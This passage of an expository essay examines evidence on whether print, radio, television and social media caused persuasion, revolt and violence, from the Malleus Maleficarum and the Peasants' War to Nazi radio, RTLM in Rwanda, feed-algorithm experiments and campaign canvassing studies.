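The main weakness is that the edition count is the same for every city in a given year, so the estimated effect of print comes from comparing years with many recent editions to years with few. Other changes across the Empire in the same decades, such as new laws, growing religious tension or better survival of court records, could produce the same pattern. The distance-weighted measure does compare cities, and it showed no relationship with trials. The researchers reply that books travel, and that an idea on paper does not weaken with distance as a neighbour's example does. That is reasonable, and more than 800 copies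 of the *Malleus* survive, but the evidence for print still lacks the comparison between more and less exposed places that Rubin's work relies on.

Printers may also have reissued the book because interest in witches was already growing. The researchers point out that only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489, which counts against purely local demand. But printers sold books far beyond their own cities, so rising demand across the region could still explain the new editions. The dates give some reason to suspect such a rise, because one of the large German hunts, at Wiesensteig in 1562 and 1563, came between the two periods in which editions appeared, 1487 to 1520 and 1574 to 1620.

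The records of particular trials give better evidence that the *Malleus* mattered. Nuremberg's council consulted the book in 1489 when considering charges against local residents, and authorities in Trier used it in the early 1580s to justify and conduct trials. Later, rulers hired self-described experts to run their hunts. The book could have these effects without persuading the public, because it gave officials who already had the power to arrest people a reason and a method. The low odds of trials in Hanseatic cities suggest that local government could block the book's influence. The researchers think that legal experts in such cities may have been reluctant to accept its rules of evidence, though these cities were also farther from the places that printed it. But free and imperial cities probably had legal experts too, and they were more likely to hold trials.

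### The German Peasants' War

The boldest claim a historian has made about print and violence concerns the German Peasants' War. According to *The Revolution of 1525*, from the online source collection German History in Documents and Images, the war was Europe's largest insurrection before the French Revolution. It began in the Black Forest in the late summer and autumn of 1524, peaked around Easter 1525, and ended with a few last risings in 1526.

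In *Der Bauernkrieg* (2024), the church historian Thomas Kaufmann argues that print started the Peasants' War. He points out that peasants had revolted several times in the preceding decades, in the movements known as the Bundschuh and the Poor Conrad, but none of these revolts drew in as many people, spread as far or led to as many deaths. He considers print the decisive difference, above all the publication of the Twelve Articles.

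Sebastian Lotzer, a journeyman furrier and lay preacher, drafted the Articles in the Swabian town of Memmingen between 27 February and 1 March 1525. The introduction to Lotzer's *Grievances and Demands* describes them as a summary of more than 300 articles from the peasants of one district, Baltringen. The Articles based their demands, including the abolition of serfdom, on the Bible. They went through 25 printings within weeks, and Bader (2016) puts the total at about 25,000 copies in two months.

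The Articles replaced local complaints, such as those about one abbot's dues or one lord's forest, with general demands that rebels in many regions could adopt. They served to mobilize peasants more than to persuade them. Serfs already knew that serfdom was a burden, but they had much to gain from knowing that people far away were making the same demands, which is the kind of situation that coordination models describe. The Articles also claimed to speak for all the peasants of the Empire, who had never acted as one body. In the words of a summary from the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, a research institute, the text "created, in a sense, what it claimed to represent".

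Kaufmann goes further, arguing that the Peasants' War would not have happened without the rapid spread of the Articles and a related text, the Memmingen Federal Ordinance. The dates do not support this if the war includes the first risings, which began about half a year before Lotzer wrote the Articles. They fit better with the weaker claim that print joined separate revolts into a larger one. According to the publisher's description of the English edition of Kaufmann's *The German Peasants' War of 1525* (2026), print linked the regions in revolt and made the war bigger than it would otherwise have been.

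Fuchs (2026), reviewing *Der Bauernkrieg*, praises Kaufmann's command of the sources but does not fully accept that print caused the war, noting that personal contacts between leading figures also spread it. Of the roughly 250 publications at the centre of Kaufmann's study, most came from supporters of the Reformation or were critical of the peasants, and the most frequently printed author was Luther, who opposed the revolt. Much of this material was therefore commentary on the war or an attempt to stop it. The peasants wrote very little of it. The University of Siegen's *The Peasants' War. A media event*, an account of a lecture by Kaufmann, attributes even the Twelve Articles to Protestant townspeople in Memmingen.

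Older grievances explain much of where the revolt took place. A long agricultural depression in the later Middle Ages had weakened the lords and given peasants more control over village life, and many villages wanted to govern themselves. German History in Documents and Images places the main centres of revolt in areas with strong local government and weak nobles. Peasants did not revolt in Switzerland, where villages had largely won self-government already, or in Bavaria, which had a very strong ruler. Basel and Zürich had active presses, so print was evidently not enough to cause a revolt where people had fewer grievances.

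Religion gave some of these grievances a new meaning. Many peasants in the southwest were serfs of Catholic monasteries and convents, the institutions Luther was attacking. In 1520 he had published *The Freedom of a Christian*, with "freedom" prominent on the cover of the German edition. His supporters later insisted that he meant spiritual freedom, but Literary Hub's *How the German Peasants' War Exposed 16th-Century Europe's Fragile Foundations* explains that freedom for a serf also meant an end to serfdom. The pamphlet could therefore have encouraged a revolt that Luther condemned.

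The north of the Empire stayed quiet during the war, and Kaufmann found that it produced almost none of the publications about the war. This is weak evidence that print caused the revolt, since printers near the fighting had the most reason to write about it. A better test would compare villages with similar grievances but different access to the Articles before the revolt, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

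Print could help rebels agree on what they wanted, but the princes had cavalry, artillery and professional soldiers, and the rebels lost all but one of their pitched battles. On 15 May 1525, the princes' troops massacred the peasants at Frankenhausen in Thuringia and captured the preacher Thomas Müntzer, whom the authorities executed twelve days later. Kaufmann estimates that about 100,000 people died in the whole war. In some regions, lords punished the rebels harshly and conceded nothing, while in others they reduced the burdens on their peasants.

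*The Long-Run Effects of Popular Uprisings* (Wahl, 2025) compares building activity in German towns from 1225 to 1825 and finds a long decline in the areas where the war took place, mainly in the south. The results suggest that a revolt of a few months could do economic damage that lasted for generations, but the paper does not examine whether print made the war more likely.

### The French Wars of Religion

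French Catholics and Huguenots, who were Calvinist Protestants, fought a series of civil wars between 1562 and 1598. Presses in Geneva supplied Protestant books to French readers, and Catholic printers answered with pamphlets and sermons. In the 1580s and 1590s, the Catholic League, an alliance of nobles and towns, published many attacks on the king, Henry III, for being too lenient towards Protestants.

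The outbreak of war followed a failure of royal power more closely than any change in printing. Protestant books had circulated in France for about forty years before civil war began in 1562, and kings had responded with persecution. Henry II died of a jousting wound in 1559, leaving large debts from his wars with the Habsburgs and a fifteen-year-old heir. The heir died the next year, and a boy of ten took the throne. Palomar College's *Religious Wars*, a chapter of a history textbook, also stresses the weakness of the Valois monarchy, along with an economic crisis that made religious conflict more desperate.

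The French crown was weak, which left great noble families free to compete for control of the government. The Guise family led the Catholics and members of the Bourbon family led the Protestants, and both could raise troops. War began after the Duke of Guise's men killed Protestant worshippers at Vassy in March 1562. The crown could rarely afford to keep an army in the field long enough to win, so the wars tended to end in settlements that neither side trusted.

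An accident of succession also explains one of the later wars. In 1584 the king's younger brother died, which made the Protestant Henry of Navarre heir to the throne. The League took up arms the next year to stop him from becoming king. Many of its pamphlets came after this crisis began, so their number is partly a result of the conflict rather than a cause of it.

Chance events in noble families could affect war independently of print. *Wars, Taxation and Representation* examines conflict in German cities from 1250 to 1710, a period that begins two centuries before Gutenberg's press. It uses the sex of a local noble's first child to predict war and finds that a firstborn daughter made conflict more likely. Nobody appears to have compared this effect with a similar estimate for presses.

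Simply comparing Europe before and after printing would not help much either. Palomar College reports that some part of Europe was at war in 90% of the years between 1500 and 1700, and that the Habsburgs were at war about two-thirds of the time. With war so common and so many possible causes, historians could find an increase in printing before almost any conflict.

Print still probably made the French wars worse. The Huguenot nobles could not have fought for long without money and soldiers from a large body of believers, which books from Geneva helped to build. Printed accounts of massacres also gave people far from the killing a reason to fear their neighbours. But preachers, letters and rumours carried the same stories, and no one has measured print's influence separately from theirs.

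In at least one clear case, printed matter directly provoked violence. In October 1534, Protestants put up printed sheets attacking the Catholic Mass in Paris and several other towns. The authorities responded by burning suspected heretics. The sheets did much more to anger a powerful opponent than to win over the public, and a measure of persuasion would miss that effect.

### The end of the pamphlet boom

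In Germany, the great wave of religious pamphlets lasted less than a decade. The University of Oregon's *The Media Revolution and Reformation* charts the output of books and pamphlets from 1501 to 1530. Both rose sharply in 1517 and 1518, pamphlets soon far outnumbered books, and output fell steeply in 1525. The total number of German-language editions quadrupled between 1518 and 1520 and nearly doubled again by 1524.

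Printings of Luther's works follow the same pattern. Presses in the Empire had issued more than 1,800 by the end of 1525, about half the total during his lifetime. That is over 200 a year from 1518 to 1525, compared with about 90 a year over the two decades before he died in 1546.

The reason output fell is less certain. The Peasants' War is an obvious candidate, since it peaked and was bloodily put down in the same year. Catholics blamed Luther for the revolt, while Luther and his followers blamed Müntzer. Printers and town councils now had good reason to be careful about pamphlets that criticised those in power. But the market may also have been saturated, as readers who already owned several attacks on the pope may not have wanted another. *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther* reports one count in which Luther's works alone made up 20% of all pamphlets published between 1500 and 1530.

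The Reformation may also have needed different books once it had won in many places. A new Protestant church had more use for Bibles, catechisms and schoolbooks than for polemics. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) provides some support for this. In Protestant cities, the output of religious works in the vernacular, the everyday language, rose by about 50% relative to Catholic cities in the decade after 1517, and by an average of 48% over three decades. This relative increase therefore lasted long after the pamphlet boom ended. These explanations are compatible, and the annual totals alone cannot distinguish between them.

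### Counter-printing, censorship and state churches

Luther's opponents were slow to answer him in print. During his lifetime, printers issued close to five of his German works for every one by a Catholic critic, according to *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther*. Catholics came closest to matching him in polemical works, where the ratio was five to three.

In the ten years before the Reformation, only 33% of works printed in the Empire were in the vernacular, and most of the rest were in Latin. Binzel and colleagues found that by 1558 to 1577, Catholic cities were printing over 50% more religious works in the vernacular than before the Reformation. The early increase was greater in Catholic cities near Protestant ones, as one would expect if competition for readers caused it. These figures count works by city and language, so they may include some non-Catholic works, but they are still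 good evidence that Luther's side did not keep its advantage in reaching people who could not read Latin.

More competition in print did not necessarily make argument calmer. In the spring of 1525 Luther published an appeal to lords and peasants to settle their dispute peacefully. When fighting broke out in Thuringia, he added a fierce passage against the rebels to a new edition. Hieronymus Emser, a Catholic opponent with a press in Dresden, then published that passage without the rest of the text. Kaufmann argues that Emser did so out of hostility, and that it made Luther look as if he had suddenly turned on the peasants and shared the blame for thousands of deaths.

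Rulers also tried to stop hostile printing. The Edict of Worms banned Luther's works in 1521 and singled out unauthorised books that spread heresy. The ban failed in the short run, as presses issued 275 editions of his works in 1520 and 390 in 1523. The Empire had many separate governments, and a printer in one city could supply readers in a stricter one. *Zensur in der frühen Reformationszeit* (Kaufmann 2026) describes a wide range of approaches in Augsburg, Nuremberg and Strasbourg alone.

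Both Catholics and Protestants supported censorship. Kaufmann notes that church and secular law had both provided for it before the Reformation, and that leading reformers in Wittenberg supported it against rivals on their own side. Elsewhere, governments relied more on licensing, which made printers responsible for what they produced. In 1557 the English crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control over most of the country's printing, and in return the guild helped to suppress illegal books. France banned books from Geneva in 1551 and required approval for new religious works, but civil war broke out eleven years later. Nobody seems to have estimated whether censorship made violence more or less likely. The French case shows only that a formal ban did not prevent a conflict that had other strong causes.

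The response with the greatest political effect was the territorial church, in which a prince or city council controlled religion within its borders. Fuchs argues that the Peasants' War strengthened the princes' power, which in many territories also helped them impose the Reformation. Luther's circle came to rely on rulers to inspect parishes and keep order. Reform had begun with much popular agitation, but governments increasingly controlled it, which left less room for pamphleteers and revolt.

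Emperor Charles V defeated an alliance of Protestant princes in 1547, once Ottoman pressure had eased, but he could not make his victory last. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 seems to have reduced conflict among the princes, and the Empire then avoided a general religious war for more than sixty years. Presses were at least as active in those years as before, so a shortage of propaganda does not explain the peace. The fighting in France also ended with a political bargain. Henry of Navarre became a Catholic in 1593, and in 1598 he gave Protestants limited rights of worship and fortified towns of their own.

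The territorial churches were harsher for ordinary believers. People who rejected their ruler's faith generally had to conform or leave, and both Protestant and Catholic governments persecuted Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism. Territorial churches also turned religious divisions into divisions between armed states, which formed rival alliances in the early seventeenth century. The Peace of Augsburg did not protect Calvinists, though several princes later adopted Calvinism. In 1618 Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic king, and the next year they offered the crown to a Calvinist prince. Their revolt drew the Empire into thirty years of war.

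## Radio, television and the internet: natural experiments

Radio left much better evidence than print. Nobody knows who read a pamphlet in 1521, but engineers can use the power, height and position of a transmitter to work out where people could hear a station. Stations changed their political content on known dates, and governments recorded votes and crimes by place. Economists have used these records to compare places that received a signal with similar places that did not. They have since done the same for television, mobile networks and social media.

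### Hills, transmitters and roll-out dates

In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance from the transmitter, and hills can block it. Researchers feed the transmitter's details and a terrain map into engineers' software, which predicts the signal's strength at each point. Broadcasters put transmitters near the audiences they want, so comparing all places with strong signals to all those with weak ones would mislead. Researchers therefore compare places at a similar altitude and distance from the transmitter, only one of which happens to lie behind a hill. The economist Benjamin Olken pioneered this approach in a 2009 study of radio and television in Indonesian villages.

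On flatter land, researchers can use differences in when a technology arrived. A new transmitter, cable channel or mobile network reaches some towns years before others, so researchers can compare how the early towns changed after it arrived with how towns that didn't have it yet changed over the same period. This comparison can mislead if the early towns were already changing differently before the technology arrived.

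Both methods measure whether people could receive a message, not whether they listened, so the results are close to intention-to-treat effects. Researchers also run placebo tests, checking for an effect where there should be none, such as on votes cast before a station carried any politics.

### German radio before and after January 1933

In Germany, the same radio stations favoured first the democratic government and then the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the period into three. Before 1929, stations broadcast music, lectures and sport, with almost no politics. That year the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy since 1919, used radio to oppose a nationalist referendum on war reparations, and political programmes favoured the government from then on. The Nazis had almost no airtime until Adolf Hitler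 became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five-week election campaign that followed, Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with 4 times in the previous ten years.

The researchers used election results from more than 900 districts. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation, so they also used distance from transmitters, and adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion and votes in 1924. They converted signal strength into the share of households it would lead one to expect had a radio subscription, and then estimated:

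change in Nazi vote share since the last election = θ × predicted subscription rate + adjustments

The estimate of θ was −0.217 in September 1930, meaning the Nazis gained less ground where radio was more available, and +0.128 in March 1933, meaning they gained more. Multiplying each figure by the average predicted subscription rate, about 19% in 1930 and 23% in 1933, gives radio's estimated effect on the national result.

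| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Side that political radio favoured | Weimar government | Nazis |
| Effect of 10 more subscriptions per 100 households on the Nazi share, in points | −2.2 | +1.3 |
| Actual Nazi share | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated share without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |
| Persuasion rate | 36.8% | 9.8% |

The reversal is convincing. Signal strength did not predict the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. Of 120 placebo tests on elections and voting trends from the 1920s, only four were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. The effect still reverses when the researchers hold each district's signal at its 1928 level, so the placing of new transmitters does not explain it.

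The size of the effect is less certain. The persuasion rates assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio, and the 1930 message, not to vote for extremists, was easier to follow than one to vote for a particular party. The 1933 figure combines the end of hostile broadcasts with the start of Nazi ones, so it probably overstates the effect of Nazi propaganda alone. Another estimate, that radio persuaded 58% of those who joined the party in the months after Hitler took office, looks too high. Joining a party that had just taken power had advantages, and the estimate relies on a guess about how many people would have joined if Germany had had no radio.

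Nazi radio cannot explain how Hitler came to office. His party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while radio coverage was mostly hostile to it, and President Hindenburg appointed him after negotiations among a few politicians. Once he was in office, radio helped him in an election during which the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. The result let the Nazis and their allies pass the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament.

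### Television and elections in the United States and Russia

The 11.6% persuasion rate for Fox News is based on a study by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007), who compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 American towns. About a fifth of the towns had the channel on cable by 2000. Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. It also raised turnout, which suggests that it got some people to vote as well as persuading others. The persuasion rate ranges from 3% to 28% depending on how they define the audience.

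Even an effect of half a percentage point can matter in a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. But Al Gore conceded after the Supreme Court stopped the recount, so power still changed hands by accepted rules.

Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) found much larger effects in Russia. In the 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. After adjusting for differences between places, they found that access to NTV lowered the government party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and cut turnout by 3.8 points. Adena and colleagues put the persuasion rate of NTV's message against the government party at 65%.

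Russian voters had weaker ties to parties than Americans did, and many had no other television news that was critical of the government. NTV also told people which party to reject, and they could respond by voting for any other party or staying at home. The high rate therefore does not mean that Russians would have obeyed any message on television. Two years later the state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV.

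### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsi had died by late July. Hutu extremists had founded a radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), in 1993. It mixed popular music and gossip with attacks on the Tutsi, and during the genocide it called for their extermination. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

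Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tested whether villages that could hear RTLM took a larger part in the killing. He calculated reception for each 90-metre square of Rwanda's hilly terrain, and measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. His 1,065 villages are about two-thirds of the total. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next larger district:

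log(prosecutions) = β × share of the village with reception + adjustments + commune effect

The estimate of β is about 0.5, so a village with full reception had about 62 to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages differed that much in reception. The average village had reception over 19% of its area, and a one-standard-deviation increase in reception (23 percentage points) raised participation by 12 to 13%.

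Militia members also seem to have spread the violence to villages that could not hear the station. Militia participation was 48% higher when reception in villages within 10 kilometres was one standard deviation higher, but reception farther away made no difference. Reception in nearby villages had no such effect on participation by ordinary civilians. Counting direct and indirect effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 prosecutions, or 10%, to RTLM. For militia participation alone, the share is 29%.

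His checks count against several other explanations. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the far less extreme state broadcaster, had no effect. A separate household survey found more deaths among the children of women living in areas with RTLM reception. The additional deaths were mainly among sons, and the killers targeted men and boys more often.

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier questioned the popular idea that radio drove the killing, known as the "radio machete". *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, reports a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as their main reason. Most said someone had recruited them in person, often a local official or a group of violent young men. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts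 date from mid-May or later. But only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed definitely come from the first month, so broadcasts from the worst weeks may be missing. Straus concluded that radio had "marginal and conditional" effects, and repeated this in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) criticises the measure of reception, pointing out that a village's reception may be a poor guide to who listened. People in nearby countries carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good, and some Rwandans did the same. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20% of people had reception. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether reception helps to predict which villages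 took a larger part in the genocide. The model ranked two randomly picked villages correctly 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

This test is weaker than it looks, because villages differed in so many ways that a factor raising participation by 12% would barely change their ranking. If people listened outside their own villages, that would usually blur the contrast between villages and so shrink the measured effect, not create a false one. The reception map may be a greater concern. The official data Yanagizawa-Drott used list a 1,000-watt RTLM transmitter on Mount Muhe and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. A radio technician told the tribunal that the mountain transmitter was the weaker of the two. If he was right, the map overstates how far the station reached.

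Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If radio caused 10% of participation, 90% had other causes. A man recruited by a neighbour could also truthfully say that radio had not led him to take part, even if the neighbour had acted on a broadcast. RTLM probably made the genocide worse without being its main cause, and the figure of 51,000 is a rough estimate.

### What audiences already believed

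Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism in some cities and reduced it in others. Adena and colleagues measured antisemitism after 1933 by the number of Jews deported before 1942 and the number of letters sent to *Der Stürmer*, a fiercely antisemitic newspaper. They attribute those early deportations mostly to denunciations. On average, a city with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and sent 22% more letters.

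During the Black Death, six centuries earlier, people in many German towns had murdered Jews, and other research had found that antisemitism persisted in those places. The researchers found that in cities with a history of such a pogrom, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as the average. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger led to 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

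Whether a city had a pogrom in 1349 is a remote measure of what its people believed in 1937, and cities without one may have differed in other ways, such as having more reluctant officials. Radio also had a stronger effect where a far-right party had done well in 1924, and this more recent measure gives some support to the finding that propaganda worked best on people who already agreed with it. The evidence that propaganda backfired is weaker because it comes mainly from the medieval measure.

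Broadcasts have also provoked a backlash across a hostile border. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and other economists (2014) studied Croatian villages where people could pick up Serbian radio after the war between the two countries. The stations were aimed at Serbs, but Croats listened too, and extreme Croatian nationalists won more votes in villages with better reception.

Research on the internet has also found that its effects depend on local attitudes. Danning cites a study by Jason Chan and colleagues which found that broadband increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas with more racism. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees between 2015 and 2017. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people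 used Facebook.

News events could have caused both the posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz looked at local internet failures and wider Facebook outages. They found that the link between posts and attacks weakened or disappeared during these outages. This is good evidence that Facebook helped spread hostility, but not that Facebook created it, since the refugees had arrived during a fierce political dispute that newspapers also covered.

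Strong beliefs can also make people resist a message they dislike. Weimar radio reduced the Nazi vote but had no detectable effect on how many people joined the party in 1932, presumably because those who joined were already committed. NTV, by contrast, changed the votes of Russians whose intentions researchers had recorded a month before the election. Media can therefore change minds as well as inflame existing hatreds, though the minds it changes mainly belong to people whose views are not yet firm.

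Education seems to have weakened RTLM's effect in Rwanda. Yanagizawa-Drott found that the effect was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. People who could read had access to dozens of independent newspapers, some of which opposed the extremists. The result is only suggestive, because better-educated communes may have differed in ways that his adjustments for wealth did not account for.

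### Who controls the medium

The German case is the clearest test of how control of radio matters, because the stations and most of the audience stayed the same while the government changed. It also shows a danger in using radio to defend a democracy. In the second half of 1932, the Weimar government centralised the regional stations under the interior ministry and ordered a daily hour of government broadcasts. Hitler took over this system a few months later. Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air helps protect a weak democracy, but such a ban works only while democrats control it.

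The political effect of mobile internet also depends on state control. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) tracked the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web browsing, across 2,232 regions of 116 countries, and combined these data with surveys of about 840,000 people from 2008 to 2017. On average, people approved less of their government after 3G arrived, but only where the state did not censor the internet. The drop was larger where the state censored newspapers and television but not the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes as 3G spread, and populist parties gained votes.

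Some of this loss of trust was justified. After the Panama Papers leak revealed hidden offshore wealth in 2016, people in regions with 3G became more aware of their own government's corruption.

East Germany does not fit any simple rule about media control. Most East Germans could watch West German television, which their government could not censor. Yet Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that people who could receive it were more satisfied with life under the communist government, probably because it entertained them. Danning cites work by Charles Crabtree and colleagues (2015) that found no link between West German television and the protests before the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

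Broadcasters can also use radio to reduce violence. In central Africa, FM stations appealed to fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army to defect and told them how to surrender safely. The rebel group had abducted many of its members as children. Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes (2020) compared areas where terrain caused differences in radio coverage and found that the messages increased defections and reduced deaths. Many of the listeners had never chosen to join and may already have wanted to leave, so the broadcasts gave them a way to do so.

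### Feed algorithms

A social network's owner controls the order in which people see each other's posts. Most large networks rank posts by algorithm instead of showing the newest first. Researchers can change this ranking for randomly chosen users, so the evidence on its effects comes from field experiments.

Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

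Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found some effects. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved those posts up or down. Seeing fewer such posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder.

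Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. It had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. This may explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect, since their participants had also used an algorithmic feed for years before losing it.

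The ranking did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. None of these experiments measured violence. They show that a platform's owner can modestly shift some opinions without publishing anything, and that the change can persist after the setting that caused it is turned off.

### Persuasion and coordination

A medium can also lead to unrest without changing anyone's opinion, by helping to coordinate people who already want to act. They may learn from it when and where to meet, that others will join, or that nobody will punish them.

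Russia's largest social network, VK, provides such a case. It began in 2006 among students at Saint Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied. Early users invited friends from home, so VK spread sooner in cities that had happened to send students to the university when Durov was there. Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Petrova (2020) compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few years earlier or later. When protests over election fraud broke out in December 2011, a city with 10% more VK users was 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest and had 19% more protesters.

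Support for the government was higher where VK was more widespread, and fewer people there had said they were ready to protest, so VK had not turned its users against the government. Protests were less likely in cities where people were divided between VK and Facebook, which makes sense if protesters needed a shared network to organise. The study therefore suggests that VK helped people coordinate protests rather than persuading them to join, though it covers one wave of mostly peaceful protest.

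Both processes were probably at work in Rwanda. RTLM told listeners that the Tutsi were a deadly threat, and it also made clear that the new government wanted the killing and would not punish it. Militia participation rose sharply only once a large share of a village could hear the station, as one would expect if men joined when they thought others would. However, the estimates are imprecise, and Yanagizawa-Drott cannot tell whether neighbouring villages responded to militia recruiters or to news passed on by word of mouth. Some perpetrators Straus interviewed thought the broadcasts were meant for local authorities, who then mobilized people.

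Coordination cannot fully explain the effects of Nazi radio. Adena and colleagues argue that signalling that persecution will go unpunished should never reduce denunciations. But denunciations seem to have fallen in cities without a medieval pogrom, so some listeners there must have changed their minds and turned against the regime.

Radio can also change what people do without changing what they privately believe. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to a radio drama about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed their ideas of what others considered normal, and they became more willing to cooperate and to voice disagreement.

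Easier communication can increase or reduce violence. Danning lists studies that linked mobile phone coverage to more collective violence in Africa, but to fewer attacks on government and American-led troops in Iraq and lower levels of violent conflict in Myanmar. In Iraq, phones probably made it safer for civilians to inform on insurgents. When a medium helps people coordinate, its effect depends on which groups need that help most.

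### Dramatic cases and missing results

Researchers chose to study radio in Nazi Germany and Rwanda because catastrophe had followed the broadcasts and people already suspected that radio had contributed. A good natural experiment can estimate what radio did in Germany, but it can't tell us how often radio has such effects. By the 1930s, stations were operating across Europe, including in democracies that survived until foreign armies invaded them. Few economists have studied the effects of radio in places where no uprising followed.

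Journals may add a further bias by preferring clear positive results. Suppose a station raises violence by 5%, and the standard error of the estimate is also 5 percentage points. An estimate then has to reach about 10% to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant positive results, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true effect. Small samples and rare events make the exaggeration worse, and both are common in research on violence.

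This concern applies to the Rwandan estimates. The effect on ordinary civilians is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than usual. The effect of reception in nearby villages, which accounts for most of the militia violence attributed to RTLM, could be as little as a quarter of the central estimate. Placebo tests reduce the risk that the results are spurious, but they can't account for studies that researchers never wrote up.

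Some less dramatic findings have appeared in print, including the East German results. Danning also cites Hollie Nyseth Brehm (2017), who found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing across Rwanda's communes, although her earlier work had found that killing began sooner where there was coverage. Across African countries, T. Camber Warren (2015) found less collective violence where more people owned radios. That is only a correlation, and countries with more radios may have had stronger governments. But the study includes countries where nothing dramatic happened, which the famous cases leave out.

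## Election campaigns: field experiments and saturation

Ordinary elections provide a less selective record of mass persuasion than dictatorships and genocides. American campaigns send mail, knock on doors and buy advertisements in thousands of races, almost all of which end peacefully. Some campaigns have let researchers withhold these messages from randomly chosen voters. In most of these experiments, campaigning shortly before a general election changed very few votes.

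One possible reason for the small effects is saturation, the point at which further messages add little. People may have heard the message many times already, have no attention to spare for it, or hear the other side just as often. If saturation is the reason, making messages cheaper will not change much.

### Campaign contact close to an election

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine of their own. They also asked other researchers for unpublished work and learned of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and had not been written up.

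In the last two months before a general election, visits and phone calls raised the favoured candidate's vote by an estimated 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% range from −0.50 to 1.66. For mail, leaflets, television and online advertisements, the estimate was 0.28 points, with a 95% range from −0.27 to 0.83. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. Where the data allowed, the estimates are for people the campaign reached, so they are not small just because many voters were not at home.

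Their own studies tested door-to-door canvassing by Working America, an organisation that campaigns on economic issues. It first recruited voters by mail for an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with a later visit. A canvasser then knocked, confirmed who had answered, and gave either the political message or an unrelated one, chosen at random. In the political version, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Everyone who answered the door was invited to further surveys.

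The pooled effect of these experiments in the last two months of the 2016 campaign was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point opposite to the intended direction, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The same organisation had raised support for its candidate in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary by about 11 points, nearly three times the average in other studies of primaries, so poor canvassing does not explain the 2016 result. Campaign contact also worked in referendums. Candidates in a primary all belong to one party, and a referendum question has no party label, so voters in both have to decide on some basis other than party.

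### How quickly the effects fade

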